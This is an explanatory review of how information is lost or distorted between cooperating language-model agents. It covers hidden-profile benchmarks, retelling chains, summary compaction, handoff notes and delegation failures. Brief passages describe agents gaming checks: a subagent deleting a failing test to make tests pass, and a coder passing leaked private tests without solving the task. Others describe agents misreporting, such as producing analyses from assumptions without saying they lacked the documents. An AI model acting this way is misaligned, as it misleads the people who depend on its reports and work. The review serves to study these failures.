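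The scores are weak evidence of how often ordinary teamwork fails. GPT-4.1 wrote most of the tasks, and Li and colleagues kept only those that it usually solved when given all the facts and usually got wrong when given only some. This selection makes each task a hidden profile, but it also means that every group starts out misled.

Most newer models still do poorly on such tasks. In Anthropic's August 2026 experiment, groups of agents chose between two options, such as two job candidates or two properties. Claude Mythos 5 groups chose correctly about 85% of the time. Groups of other models did so 17–36% of the time, below the 50% expected from chance. Each model had 400 trials, so the margin of error is at most about five percentage points, far too small to explain Mythos 5's lead.

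One of the HiddenBench tasks shows why it is hard to pick the right fact to send. Four agents have to choose where to evacuate people: West City (across a bridge), East Town (through a tunnel) or North Hill. One agent knows that the river is just below the level of the bridge, and another that a dam upstream is about to release water. A third knows that a supply truck was heading for the tunnel, and a fourth that a fire has blocked the truck. Each fact looks minor by itself, but the first two together rule out the bridge, and the last two rule out the tunnel. An agent that sensibly mentions whatever seems important may therefore leave out a fact the group needs.

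### Silence, or failure to yield?

A group can fail because its agents never state their private facts, or because they state them and the others do not change their minds. Most of the evidence on language models supports the first explanation. On 18 HiddenBench tasks, Li and colleagues had the software add everything an agent knew to its first message. Accuracy rose from 3.7% to 92.6% for GPT-4.1 and from 17.3% to 98.2% for Gemini-2.5-Flash. The gains would have been much smaller if the agents had kept to their first choice after hearing the other facts.

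In *Rare, Relevant, and Still Wrong*, Imel, Charradi and colleagues (2026) examined what agents said in free discussions of the same tasks. Groups running DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash stated private facts in full in only 1.7% of cases. The true share is probably higher, because the search looked for matching text and would have missed some paraphrases. Still, a second measurement supports the finding. A fresh copy of the model was right 25.6% of the time when it decided from the whole transcript, compared with 35.9% with no notes and 89.7% with every fact. The transcripts apparently repeated the misleading shared facts and contained little else of use.

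The instructions again explain part of this, because the discussion prompt, which follows HiddenBench's procedure, tells agents to keep each reply to one or two sentences. Asking agents to state their evidence before making a recommendation raised accuracy from the transcript by about 31 points for Llama-3.1-8B but made no detectable difference for Qwen2.5-7B. Silence is also not inevitable, since in *When Truth Is Distributed* (2026), honest agents that each held part of the evidence pooled it and recovered the facts.

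People seem to have more trouble giving up a first preference. In *Beyond group-level explanations for the failure of groups to solve hidden profiles*, Faulmüller, Kerschreiter and colleagues (2010) gave students part of the information about three candidates for a professorship and asked which they preferred. The students then read the record of an invented discussion that contained all 35 facts, and chose again. From two such experiments, Faulmüller and colleagues estimate that almost half of human groups would fail even if their members shared every fact, because people judge facts that support their first preference to be better evidence. Such failures also occur without conflicting interests. In the experiment in *Information Exchange in Group Decision Making*, most groups chose the inferior option even though all their members wanted the same thing and had money at stake.

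Agents do fail to yield when one is more able than the others. Pappu, El and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back*, put four different models in a team to discuss difficult exam questions. The teams scored between 6.3% and 41.1% below their best member, even when the researchers told them which member was the expert. They tended to compromise between the expert's view and everyone else's. This is a harder test of yielding than a hidden profile, because an expert on an exam question often has no new fact to show the others, only better judgement.

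Compromise also limited the harm a single saboteur could do. An agent that defers to every lone dissenter is easy to fool, as Anthropic's separate experiment with a lying scout illustrates.

An agent can also have all the facts it needs and weigh them badly. In another experiment, Imel and colleagues gave the deciding model a complete list of facts, each tagged with the names of the agents that had stated it. In tasks where the misleading facts were shared and the useful ones private, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash chose correctly 72.8% of the time with the tags and 97.2% without them. The model gave extra weight to facts tagged with four names, even though four names were no better evidence than one, since all four agents had received those facts from the experimenters.

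### Bringing private facts out

Giving priority to facts that few other agents have mentioned works well when those facts are the helpful ones, as the private facts always are in HiddenBench. With Qwen2.5-7B on that benchmark, notes containing only the private facts led to 91% accuracy, compared with about 70% for notes containing all the facts and 6% for notes containing only the shared ones. Imel and colleagues wrote 480 tasks in which the helpful facts, the misleading facts or both could be private, and limited the length of the notes. On these tasks, keeping the rarest facts first led to 64.0% accuracy, no better than keeping facts at random (64.5%).

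Keeping the facts relevant to the decision did better on average, at 72.6%, but it scored more than 20 points below the rarest-first rule in the classic arrangement, where the misleading facts are shared. A misleading fact can be both true and relevant. In one task, a hospital has to choose a supplier of scanners. One supplier has a perfect record in electrical safety inspections, but its engineers took nine days to respond to urgent faults. A message that mentions the inspections but not the slow response is true and relevant, yet it may still lead to the wrong choice. The balance between the options in the remaining facts predicted accuracy, whichever rule had selected those facts.

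Changing the discussion procedure helps more. Li and colleagues tried a procedure in which, for two rounds, each agent shares one or two facts relevant to the decision and gives a reason why the current favourite may be wrong. Each agent then summarises the strongest evidence and the remaining doubts before voting. On the 18 tasks, GPT-4.1's accuracy rose from 3.7% to 80.0% and Gemini-2.5-Flash's from 17.3% to 72.7%, even though the agents were not told that some facts were private. Just telling GPT-4.1 agents to share all their information brought their accuracy to only 46.7% in a test on three tasks.

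*Consilience* (Babu, Kaur et al., 2026) adds a controller that manages the discussion without taking part in it. After every message, each agent reports a probability for each option. The controller uses these reports and the transcript to estimate the group's uncertainty and disagreement, and whether the last message added anything new. It then asks either the agent that disagrees most to explain or challenge the leading answer, or the agent that has spoken least for a fact nobody has mentioned. Across 12 models, the best version averaged 83% on HiddenBench, compared with 26% when agents simply spoke in turn. With DeepSeek-V4-Pro, accuracy rose from 43% to 100%. Removing the requests to quiet agents for new facts hurt performance more than removing any other kind of intervention, which again suggests that the main problem was agents staying silent.

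The comparison has two weaknesses. The controller tries every possible intervention before choosing one, so it uses far more computation than taking turns. Babu and colleagues also took the 26% from earlier results on all 65 tasks, while their own scores may come from a smaller set, since they are all multiples of 1/45. Neither weakness is likely to account for the 57-point gap.

### Removing parts of a message

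Hidden-profile tasks test whether facts reach other agents. Messages between agents also contain answers, arguments and checks, and Chun and Ahmed (2026), in *What Do Agents Communicate?*, tried to find out which of these matter. They ran five multi-agent designs, each with three agents, on 4,133 questions in mathematics, general knowledge and code. GPT-4o then sorted the sentences of every message into five categories: an answer, the reasoning behind it, a check of either, a reference to another agent's work, and a statement that the answer is unchanged. In the main experiment, which used a technique called occlusion, the software replaced all the sentences of one category with a mask before passing the message on.

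The table gives the average change in accuracy over the five designs, in percentage points, for two versions of the model Qwen2.5-32B.

| Questions | Answers removed, Coder version | Answers removed, Instruct version | Reasoning removed, Coder version | Reasoning removed, Instruct version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | +6.5 | +8.4 | +2.0 | −1.1 |
| General knowledge | +0.3 | +1.3 | −1.7 | −0.9 |
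| Code | +4.3 | +2.1 | +1.0 | −0.8 |

Removing answers helped, perhaps because the next agent had to work out the question instead of copying. Chun and Ahmed conclude that reasoning is critical, but removing it made little difference on average. The effect was large in some chains, but its direction varied. In a chain of a planner, a solver and a reviewer, removing the reasoning lowered the Coder version's accuracy in mathematics from 59% to 43%. In a chain of three agents with identical instructions, it raised accuracy from 33% to 48%. The planner's reasoning is the plan that the solver has to follow, whereas each of the identical agents sees the question and can solve it from scratch. Reasoning seems to be worth sending when the next agent has to build on it, and may do harm when that agent could solve the problem on its own.

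The results for the rarer categories are hard to trust. Removing statements that the answer was unchanged appears to raise one design's accuracy on code from 35% to 100%, although fewer than 1% of its messages contained such a statement. Changing so few messages cannot have fixed two-thirds of the tasks, so the 100% was probably measured only on the few tasks where the statement occurred.

Chun and Ahmed used their findings to design a repair method, Category-Aware Recovery Augmentation (CARA). It instructs every agent to include sections labelled "Reasoning" and "Verification", and every agent after the first to add one labelled "Reference" that responds to earlier messages. The software searches each message for these labels and returns it to the agent up to three times if a required label is missing. It checks only that the label is there, so an agent can pass with an empty or mistaken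 verification.

The paper's headline figure is that CARA recovers up to 86% of failed cases, but these are tasks that the original system had solved and that failed only after the masking. Leaving the messages alone would have done at least as well. Tasks that failed both before and after masking are more informative, and CARA recovered between 4% and 30% of these on average, depending on the model and the type of question. Some would probably have succeeded on a second attempt anyway, because the agents' outputs vary from run to run, and Chun and Ahmed did not rerun the original system to find out how many. They also applied CARA only to failures, so it is unknown how many correct answers the extra requirements would have spoiled. A fair comparison would run the original system and CARA on the same new tasks with the same number of tokens, since CARA used nearly three times as many in some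 designs.

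## What happens when messages are passed on repeatedly

In a long project, agents often work from earlier agents' summaries of other summaries. Each rewrite may change a message's wording and tone but keep its facts, or it may lose facts. It may also drop clues to something no agent has worked out yet.

Researchers study such changes with transmission chains, a method the psychologist Frederic Bartlett introduced in 1932. One participant receives a text and retells it to a second, who retells it to a third without having seen the original, as in the children's game of telephone. Researchers run many chains from the same text to distinguish consistent changes from accidents in a single chain.

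Iterated learning, a theory of such chains, predicts that they drift towards what their members already expect. Suppose a project uses version 3.11 of the programming language Python. Agents that have read nothing about the project give version 3.11 a 20% chance and version 3.12 an 80% chance, and each agent's note names the wrong version one time in ten. For an agent that reads "3.11", the odds in favour of 3.11 are 0.2 × 0.9 to 0.8 × 0.1, which makes it 69% likely. If each agent adopts a version with the probability it assigns to that version, the chance of adopting 3.11 falls from 100% for the first agent, which knows the project, to 63% for the second, 43% for the third and about 20% for the eleventh. By then the chain carries almost no information about the project, only the agents' initial expectation. (The result depends on how agents choose. If they always adopted the more probable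 version, they would simply believe each note, and the chance would drift to 50%.)

### Drift in wording and tone

Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024), in *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, ran chains of 50 retellings with older models such as GPT-3.5 and Llama 3. They started from 20 human-written texts and told the agents to rephrase, take inspiration from or continue the text they received. After each step they measured the text's toxicity, positivity, reading difficulty and length.

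They were looking for attractors, values towards which texts move wherever they start. To find them, they fitted a straight line that predicts a text's final value from its initial one:

final value = a + s × initial value.

If s lies between −1 and 1, repeating the chain brings the value closer to the attractor, a/(1 − s), whose strength is 1 − s. For example, if a is 500 characters and s is 0.5, a 2,000-character text shrinks to 1,500 characters after one chain and 1,250 after two, and approaches 1,000.

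Every combination of model, instruction and property had an attractor, but this only requires texts to differ less at the end than at the beginning. The strength of the attractors is more informative. Attraction was weakest when agents had to rephrase a text and strongest when they had to continue it, so freedom to change a text speeds up the drift. Toxicity had the strongest attractors and quickly fell to nearly zero. GPT-3.5 tended to shorten texts, while GPT-4o mini tended to lengthen them.

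The result after one step was often a poor predictor of the result after the whole chain. For example, when agents took inspiration from the previous text, Mistral 7B's texts were less toxic than Llama 3 8B's after one step but much more toxic after nine.

A senior agent may rely on a message's tone to judge how strong the evidence is, so a change of tone can matter. In *Lost Before Translation*, Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026) wrote ten versions of a short text on artificial sweeteners, ranging from very tentative to absolutely certain, and sent each through 100 chains of 100 agents running Gemini 3.0 Flash. On a scale of assertiveness from 0 to 10, the texts started between 2.4 and 7.2 and all ended near 4.4, as tentative texts became more confident and confident ones more cautious. A reader at the end of such a chain could hardly tell a guess from an established result.

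Emotional tone sometimes lasted through the chain and then changed in the final message. After 100 retellings, a language-model judge still classified 96% of the originally anxious posts as anxious. When another agent then rewrote each text for a human reader, that share fell to 27%, and 55% were classified as hopeful. If agents' status reports changed in the same way, a warning could pass intact through many agents and lose its urgency in the final report to a person.

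### Loss of facts

In another experiment, Ghafouri and Ferrara used an invented 195-word news article about a city's plan to renovate its libraries. They tracked 26 details, including names, dates, figures, quotations and expressions of doubt. After 100 retellings, an average of 8.8 details remained in a text of about 50 words. Most of the loss occurred in the first 20 retellings. The city's name always survived, but quotations, percentages and expressions of doubt typically disappeared within three retellings. Part of the loss came from the instruction, which told each agent to share the important parts of the text and so allowed it to leave out minor quotations.

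The researchers then gave people either original or retold texts, with about 200 participants for each type of content. On four factual questions, readers of the original news article were right 81% of the time, compared with 42% for readers of the retold version. Ghafouri and Ferrara conclude that retelling makes a text seem more polished and credible while it conveys less. Their surveys support both claims, but with different texts. The evidence for greater credibility comes from the texts on sweeteners, whose credibility ratings were 0.6 to 0.9 points higher on a seven-point scale after retelling. Readers of the retold news article rated it as less informative than readers of the original did, so they seem to have noticed that something was missing.

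Facts can also change instead of disappearing. In *LLM as a Broken Telephone*, Mohamed, Geng and colleagues (2025) had small models translate English texts into another language and back 100 times. One news item originally described a lorry driver who was fined after his load of slabs fell off and wrecked a car worth £50,000. In the version produced after 100 rounds through Thai, a small car received $50,000 in compensation after colliding with a large rock, and there was an explosion.

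On news articles, the measured rate of factual loss was about four to five times as high through Thai as through French. Mohamed and colleagues suggest this is because the models had seen less Thai in training. In chains that went through both languages and used two models, the original supported only 6.3% of the statements in the text after ten rounds. Adding Chinese and German lowered this to 5.4%, and both kinds of chain had fallen to 4% after 100 rounds.

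A lower temperature and a more restrictive prompt both reduced the damage. Temperature controls how much randomness a model uses when it picks each word. In translations through French, accuracy at a temperature near zero fell slightly in the first two rounds and then stayed level, while at a temperature of 1 it kept falling. Accuracy probably leveled off because a model with almost no randomness gives the same output for the same input, so once a text comes back from French unchanged, every later round repeats it. The more restrictive prompt told the model in detail to preserve the meaning and add nothing.

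Current models can pass on facts almost perfectly when that is their only task. In *Faithful, Not Corrective*, Zeng (2026) gave agents project briefs containing 12 facts, such as who was responsible for a step or what was prohibited. Each agent had to reissue the complete brief. After six handoffs, chains running a strong commercial model still conveyed at least 97% of the facts, whichever message format they used. Chains running a very small model, with 1.5 billion parameters, conveyed between 61% and 82%.

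Zeng also distinguished lost facts from reworded ones by checking each message in two ways. A program searched for the original phrases, and a strong model tried to answer questions from the message. In one format, the strong chains scored about eight points higher on the questions than on the phrase search, because they had rephrased some facts without losing them.

In the chains that lost the most information, the agents either were weak models or did more than copy the message, such as translating it or selecting what was important. Zeng tested whether an extra task alone would do harm by asking each agent to analyse the most urgent item before passing on the brief. The strong model's accuracy changed by less than two percentage points. In real projects, though, agents usually have to shorten what they pass on.

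### Summaries of summaries

A single agent can pass information to itself repeatedly through summaries. To make room in its context, it replaces its history with a summary, a step called compaction, and each new summary builds on the previous one. *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026) calls the resulting gradual loss of information summarization drift, and gives the example of a history of 350 exchanges that is summarized at least three times in a week.

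*Facts as First Class Objects* (2026) measured how well a project's requirements survive repeated summarization. The experiment scattered 20 unusual requirements, such as using Python 3.11 instead of 3.12, through an 88-turn conversation. The summaries preserved 91% of them after one round, 62% after two and 46% after three. The requirements that were not fully preserved survived in part after the first round, but almost all were missing entirely after the second and third. An agent that no longer has a requirement will probably use the ordinary default, much as iterated-learning theory predicts, and a reader may not notice because the default looks reasonable. Some of the decline is due to heavier compression rather than repetition, because the summaries had to fit within one ninth of the history's length in the first round but about one thirty-first in the third.

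Requirements are especially easy to lose because an agent may have no other way to find them. In *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026), agents kept information they could reread in files but lost some of the rules that existed only in their context. On average, about one of three rules was missing after the first compaction and about two after the tenth. Test scores can fail to reflect this loss because an agent can finish a coding task by rereading the code, even if it has forgotten that it was not supposed to change a particular file. In the same study, for the two models with million-token context windows, performance hardly depended on how full the context was when compaction began.

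### The handoff experiment

In all these studies, the first agent received the information in words. But an agent that takes over unfinished work may need things its predecessor had only begun to work out. Liu (2026) studied this situation experimentally in *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood*.

The experiment used 56 small text-based worlds with hidden rules. In one, the agent sees two dials, two buttons and four lamps. Two of the lamps show the correct dial settings. One button starts a timed operation and the other completes it, but only if the dials are right and the agent has made one further move first. If the agent takes too long, everything stops. The agent reaches the goal after four successful operations. It isn't told the rules or the goal, so it has to learn them by trying things.

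Each attempt, or life, earns between 0 and 5 marks. Every life starts from a different arrangement of the same world, so a successor has to know the rules and cannot just repeat a sequence of moves. A designer's note states all the rules in at most 300 characters. One model reached the goal in 95.8% of lives with this note and in 0.6% without it during the selection of the worlds, so a good enough note could pass on everything an agent needed.

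Liu had a single agent play eight lives, remembering all of them, and compared it with a chain of eight agents that played one life each. An agent in the chain received only a note of up to 300 characters from its predecessor, played its life, and then wrote a new note based on the old one and its own experience. The table gives average marks, which for the chain and the single agent cover lives five to eight.

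| Model | No information | Chain of notes | Single agent | Designer's note | Share of learning lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 2.21 | 4.12 | 4.57 | 4.99 | 19% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 1.96 | 3.77 | 4.41 | 4.96 | 26% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 1.41 | 2.40 | 3.07 | 4.68 | 40% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 1.30 | 1.94 | 2.52 | 4.61 | 48% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 1.25 | 1.87 | 2.13 | 4.62 | 30% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash (31 worlds) | 1.12 | 1.79 | 2.22 | 4.89 | 39% |

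The last column gives the chain's shortfall as a percentage of what the single agent gained from its own history. With GPT-6.1 Sol, the single agent gained 2.45 marks and the chain fell 0.64 marks short of that, or 26%. The chains kept improving, but slowly. After eight lives, they had reached the level that a single agent reached after about four lives with most models, and after two and a half to three with the other two.

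### Separating the causes

The chain differs from the single agent in three ways. A new agent takes over each time, the past has to fit into 300 characters, and each note builds on the previous note instead of the original events. Liu separated these effects with two further chains. In the first, each new agent received the complete record of earlier lives and no note. In the second, each agent played from a 300-character note, but the note's writer could read the complete record.

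If M is the single agent's score, F the score with the full record, C the score with notes written from the record and R the score with ordinary notes, then the loss divides exactly:

M − R = (M − F) + (F − C) + (C − R).

M − F is the number of marks lost by changing the agent, F − C the number lost by compressing the record once, and C − R the additional number lost by compressing it repeatedly. The next table gives these losses for the ten worlds on which each model had lost most.

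| Model | Total loss | Changing the agent | Compressing once | Compressing repeatedly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 1.31 | −0.49 | 0.72 | 1.08 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 2.59 | −0.05 | 0.82 | 1.82 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 2.03 | 0.30 | 0.92 | 0.81 |

Replacing the agent did not clearly reduce performance. Fresh agents given the full record did about as well as the agent that had experienced the events, and with GPT-6 Astra they did slightly better. Compressing the record once reduced performance moderately. For the two strongest models, repeated compression caused the largest loss, and writing each note from the full record recovered 82% of that loss for GPT-6 Astra and 70% for GPT-6.1 Sol. It recovered only 40% for the weaker GPT-5.6 Terra, apparently because that model was also worse at summarising a full record.

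The 70–82% is probably too high as a general estimate. The ten worlds were those where the chain had done worst compared with the single agent, and some of that gap was presumably bad luck in the few chains Liu ran on each world. Bad luck tends not to repeat, so almost any new condition would have looked better. GPT-6.1 Sol's results avoid this problem because they cover all 56 worlds. Writing from the record recovered 0.39 of the 0.64 marks lost, or 61%, though the uncertainty is wide (0.15 to 0.64 marks). The selection does not undermine the finding about changing the agent, since fresh agents matched the single agent even on worlds chosen in its favour.

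Longer notes also helped. On its ten worst worlds, GPT-6.1 Sol's ordinary chain scored 1.65 with 300-character notes and 3.83 with 1,500-character notes, slightly above the 3.47 it scored with 300-character notes written from the full record. The 300-character limit clearly hurts a writer without the record, though Liu argues that it is not the real constraint, because a writer with the record manages well within it. A longer note has room for raw observations that a later agent may be able to interpret.

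Better instructions made little difference. With 300-character notes, GPT-6.1 Sol's score stayed between 1.57 and 1.98 when the writer was asked to revise the inherited note or to list what was confirmed, ruled out and still open.

### Unfinished understanding

The contents of the notes help explain the loss. Liu had a model check each note against the list of true rules. The GPT-6.1 Sol chain usually preserved conclusions but rarely reached new ones. If a note stated a rule correctly, the next note also did so 89% of the time, but if a rule was missing, it appeared in the next note only 14% of the time.

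Suppose a program crashes only on computers that are set to French and have little free memory. One agent sees a crash on such a computer. The next sees the program run normally on a French-language computer with plenty of memory, and a third sees it run normally on an English-language one with little memory. An agent with all three logs could work out the rule. But if each agent has only its own log and a short note, it has no reason to mention the language or the memory, so no agent gets to compare these details. They were left out because no agent could yet tell that they mattered, not because an agent forgot a known fact or misunderstood a message.

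If this explanation is right, the loss should be small wherever one life is enough to find the rules. The chain lost only 0.03 marks in the 13 worlds that GPT-6.1 Sol's single agent solved within two lives, 0.62 in worlds that took it three or four lives, and 1.01 in worlds that took it longer or that it never solved. The weaker models lost most in other, easier worlds. More capable models will therefore not necessarily make handoffs safe, because people are likely to give them harder problems that again take several attempts to understand.

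Human chains did better in the experiment that inspired Liu's. Tessler and colleagues reported in 2021 that chains of eight people, in which each person had two lives in an unfamiliar video game, learned about as fast as individuals with unlimited lives. The comparison is not exact, because Liu's agents had only one life each and always met a new arrangement.

Liu recommends storing the raw record outside the agent's working context and giving it to whoever writes the next summary. In the release example, a team lead that takes over half-finished testing would get the logs of every earlier session, not just the latest summary. This is harder when the record is too long for any model to read at once, which is often why the summary exists. The summary writer would then have to search the record, and the experiment did not test how well that works. The experiment also used small, artificial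 worlds, so its percentages may not hold for software projects.

### Do small errors grow explosively?

Some writers claim that errors in agent chains multiply until the system fails. Dexing Liu (2026), in *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems*, proposes that disorder S grows exponentially with the number of rounds t:

S(t) = S₀e^(αt),

with α at about 0.0046, so that disorder doubles every 150 rounds. The paper promotes a remedy developed by the author. The formula cannot hold for long, because the paper defines S as a weighted average of three error rates, which cannot exceed 1. A system that started at 0.1 would reach this maximum after about 500 rounds.

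The paper's own measurements of agent pipelines do not fit explosive growth either. Consistency was 100% after one step, 87% after two, 74% after three, 52% after five and 24% after ten. Each additional step removed 13% to 16% of the remaining consistency, so the loss was serious but slowed as consistency fell. Errors rose by about 13 percentage points per step at first, but by fewer than six per step between the fifth and the tenth.

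The same is true of the chance that something goes wrong at least once. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) gives the formula for a chain of d agents that each fail independently with probability p:

P(at least one failure) = 1 − (1 − p)^d.

If each agent has a 5% failure rate, the chance that the final result is wrong is 23% with five agents, 40% with ten and 64% with twenty. The first agent adds five percentage points, and the twentieth adds less than two. If later agents can sometimes correct earlier ones, the chance is lower than these figures.

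Other chains also lost most at the beginning.

| Chain | Early in the chain | Late in the chain |
|---|---|---|
| News article retold by Gemini 3.0 Flash | About 9 of 26 details left after 20 retellings | 8.8 left after 100 |
| Translation through French and Thai | 6.3% of statements supported after 10 rounds | 4% after 100 |
| Rules in an agent's context | About 2 of 3 left after one compaction | About 1 left after ten |

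The 20 project requirements are a partial exception. The share of them that the summaries preserved in full fell by nine percentage points in the first round, 29 in the second and 16 in the third. Three rounds are too few to establish a pattern, and the compression also became heavier with each round.

Fan, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Information Fidelity in Tool-Using LLM Agents*, prove that total distortion over a series of tool calls grows at most linearly, which they say rules out exponential failure. But they score each response's distortion between 0 and 1 and add up the scores, so the total after 100 calls cannot exceed 100 whatever the agents do. The more substantial result is that the total stays close to its expected value, with deviations that grow only with the square root of the number of calls. This result assumes that each response has less and less influence on later ones,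 which already excludes a runaway error. In tests on three small models, distortion per call did stay roughly constant.

A more direct test is to plant an error and see whether it causes others. Zeng replaced one person's name with a wrong one after the third handoff in chains running the small model, and compared these chains with otherwise identical ones. The wrong name was still there after the sixth handoff in 83–100% of chains, depending on the format. It had no detectable effect on the other 11 facts. The agents could not have corrected the name, since nothing else in the brief indicated who the right person was.

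Those agents only copied the brief, whereas agents that act on a false note could then collect misleading evidence. *What to Keep, What to Forget* (2026) predicts that errors will grow faster than linearly because a mistake stored in an agent's memory influences what the agent looks up next, and therefore what goes into the next summary. An agent that can return to the raw record should avoid this.

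The handoff experiment offers some evidence, because its agents acted on their notes. When a GPT-6.1 Sol note misstated a rule, the next note repeated the mistake 60% of the time and corrected it only 16% of the time. Even so, only about 6% of the rules in late notes were misstated, and the chains' scores continued to rise. But each of those agents played a new life, and the world's responses did not depend on the note. An agent that uses a mistaken summary to decide which files to open may never see evidence that the summary is wrong. Planting a false statement in such an agent's memory and counting the new errors after each round of work would test the prediction directly.

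## How instructions are misunderstood on the way down

An instruction can also reach a subagent word for word and still lead to the wrong work. Suppose the team lead in the release example writes, "Fix the installer problem and make sure the tests pass." The meaning is clear to the team lead, whose context contains the test logs and the top agent's orders, but the subagent has only the sentence. It doesn't know that most customers use Windows, so it may check the fix on Linux. The installer has two known bugs, and "the installer problem" could refer to either. The top agent has ruled out any change to customers' settings files, but the team lead did not pass that limit on. Another subagent is already editing the installer script, so one may overwrite the other's work.

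*Cross-Disciplinary Taxonomy and Modeling of Misunderstanding Generation, Amplification, and Detection* (Abbaschian, 2026) defines a misunderstanding as a significant difference between the meaning a speaker intended and the meaning the listener reconstructs. Missing information often causes misunderstandings, but either can occur without the other. A subagent that notices it can't tell which bug to fix lacks information but has misunderstood nothing, and one more sentence would help it. A subagent that deletes a failing test to "make sure the tests pass" has misunderstood an instruction that most programmers would have read correctly, and it needs some way to find out that it is wrong.

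People catch such errors through clarification and repair. A listener who is unsure asks "Which bug?" before starting. If the listener has already misunderstood, their reply often reveals it, and the speaker corrects them. Research that Abbaschian cites found that people start a repair about every 1.4 minutes of conversation. A subagent that receives one prompt and returns one report has no such exchange, so the first sign of a misunderstanding may be the finished work. Even when the software allows questions, the subagent has to notice that it needs to ask one. According to relevance theory, an account of how people interpret speech, listeners accept the first reading that meets their expectations. A subagent could similarly settle on whichever installer bug it finds first.

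Current agents sometimes repair a misunderstanding. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram and colleagues, 2026) analysed more than 2,500 runs in which agents with separate files worked for different people or organisations. Some agents asked others to analyse documents that only the asking agent had. One recipient replied, "I do NOT hold the prime contract", and suggested that the asker look on its own machine. Other recipients produced an analysis from assumptions and did not mention that they lacked the documents.

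### Writing a prompt for each role

A senior agent can prevent many misunderstandings by working out what each subagent needs to know. *PerspectiveGap* (Sun, Ren and colleagues, 2026) tested this skill in 33 commercial models. Each of its 110 scenarios lists two to six roles, such as a coder and a reviewer, and 7 to 13 pieces of information in random order. One piece is a distractor that no subagent needs, such as advice on writing prompts, though it may look useful to the model being tested. The answer key gives each role exactly the pieces it needs.

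The model does each scenario in two ways. In one, it lists the pieces each role should get. In the other, it writes the actual prompts, and a program checks them for the distinctive wording of each piece. To pass, the model has to give every role everything it needs and nothing else. The table shows results for four of the models. The last two columns come from the listing task and count a piece once for each role that wrongly received it.

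| Model | Passed when listing | Passed when writing | Unneeded pieces per scenario | Distractors among them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 55.5% | 68.6% | 0.49 | 0.02 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 37.3% | 26.8% | 0.88 | 0.42 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 38.6% | 24.1% | 0.40 | 0.38 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 20.0% | 23.6% | 0.25 | 0.24 |

Across both tasks, GPT-5.5 passed 62.0% of the time, while the average model passed 17.2%. The newer GPT-5.6 Terra and GPT-5.6 Sol passed less often than GPT-5.5, at 42.7% and 35.7%. The average model gave out 2.18 unneeded pieces of information per scenario.

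Some unneeded pieces could do harm. If a coder receives the private tests meant for a reviewer, it can write code that passes those tests without solving the problem. Models also confused which agents owned which files. In a layout where a first group of agents writes a plan in one file and a second group writes the solution in another, models sent the instructions about a file to the wrong agents about a quarter of the time. In a similar layout with several candidates working in parallel, they did so less than 8% of the time. More strangely, models put the instruction to read a file inside that file, where an agent would see it only after opening the file.

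Models also left out background that several roles needed. Depending on the layout, 12–39% of the roles that produce work and 17–45% of the reviewing roles did not get it. Such omissions seem to matter at least as much as leaks for some models. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave out only 0.25 unneeded pieces per scenario, so at least 75% of its lists contained none, yet it passed only 20% of the time. This means that in more than half of its attempts, its only mistake was leaving out something a role needed.

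The pass mark is stricter than most real work requires. A capable subagent can often ignore an extra sentence, although too much context badly hurt the small Qwen model's performance in the experiment by Xie and colleagues. Sun and colleagues did not run the subagents, so we don't know how many of the faulty prompts would have led to bad results.

### Counting failures in complete runs

*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) looks for failures in traces, the records of everything the agents in a system wrote and did. Six experts studied 150 traces and identified 14 kinds of failure, which make up the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy (MAST). OpenAI's o1 model then used the taxonomy to label 1,642 traces from seven systems. In a check against human experts, o1 found 77% of the failures the experts had marked, and the experts had also marked 83% of the failures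 o1 reported.

The latest version of the paper puts 44.2% of failures down to system design, such as agents that repeat steps or don't know when to stop. Another 32.3% fall under misalignment between agents, which here means poor coordination, not harmful aims. The remaining 23.5% concern checking, such as a reviewer that confirms a program runs but not that it does its job. Three of the 14 kinds directly concern communication:

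| Failure | Share of all failures |
|---|---|
| Acting on a wrong assumption instead of asking for clarification | 6.8% |
| Ignoring another agent's input | 1.9% |
| Withholding important information | 0.85% |

Together these make up less than 10% of the failures. The shares for all 14 kinds add up to 100%, so they are percentages of failures, not of runs. The low figure for withheld information is hard to interpret, because the same exchange can often fit more than one label. In one trace, a supervisor agent tries to log in to a phone app with an email address. The agent that operates the app has access to documentation showing that the username is a phone number, but it reports only that the login details are wrong. The supervisor does not ask what the app expects, and the logins keep failing. Cemri and colleagues label this withheld information, but a question from the supervisor would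 also have solved the problem.

They attribute such failures to a weak theory of mind, the ability to work out what someone else knows and needs. Reid and colleagues also list it among the main ways systems of agents fail. Better instructions can make up for some of this weakness. In ChatDev, a system that imitates a software company, clearer role descriptions raised the success rate by 9.4% with the same model and user request.

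The MAST traces come from models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which are now far behind the best. *Training LLMs for Multi-Agent Collaboration with Verifiable Information Rewards* (2026) applies the same labels to three small open models and finds withheld information in about 18.5% of conversations. This figure is not directly comparable with the 0.85% from MAST, which is a share of failures. Some of the newer conversations also come from HiddenBench, where agents hold different facts by design. Training made the agents less likely to ignore one another or to proceed without asking for clarification, but withholding stayed almost the same, at 18.7%.

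Pitre, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, labelled 3,211 failed debates between agents. The agents failed to recover from an error in 94.9% of the debates, and in 83.4% they went wrong in reaching a decision, for example by agreeing too early. We can learn little about delegation from these figures, because the agents in a debate usually work on the same question and no agent has to explain a task to another.

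In a comparison group of 500 successful debates, 91% contained at least one error. Faulty reasoning was equally common in the failed and successful debates, at 35%. But agents stuck to a wrong framing of the question in 60% of the failed debates and only 8% of the successful ones. Some of this difference is inevitable, because a debate that corrects its errors is more likely to end with the right answer. Still, the difference suggests that builders could gain more by helping agents notice and correct misunderstandings than by trying to prevent every one.

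### Limits that disappear when the work is divided

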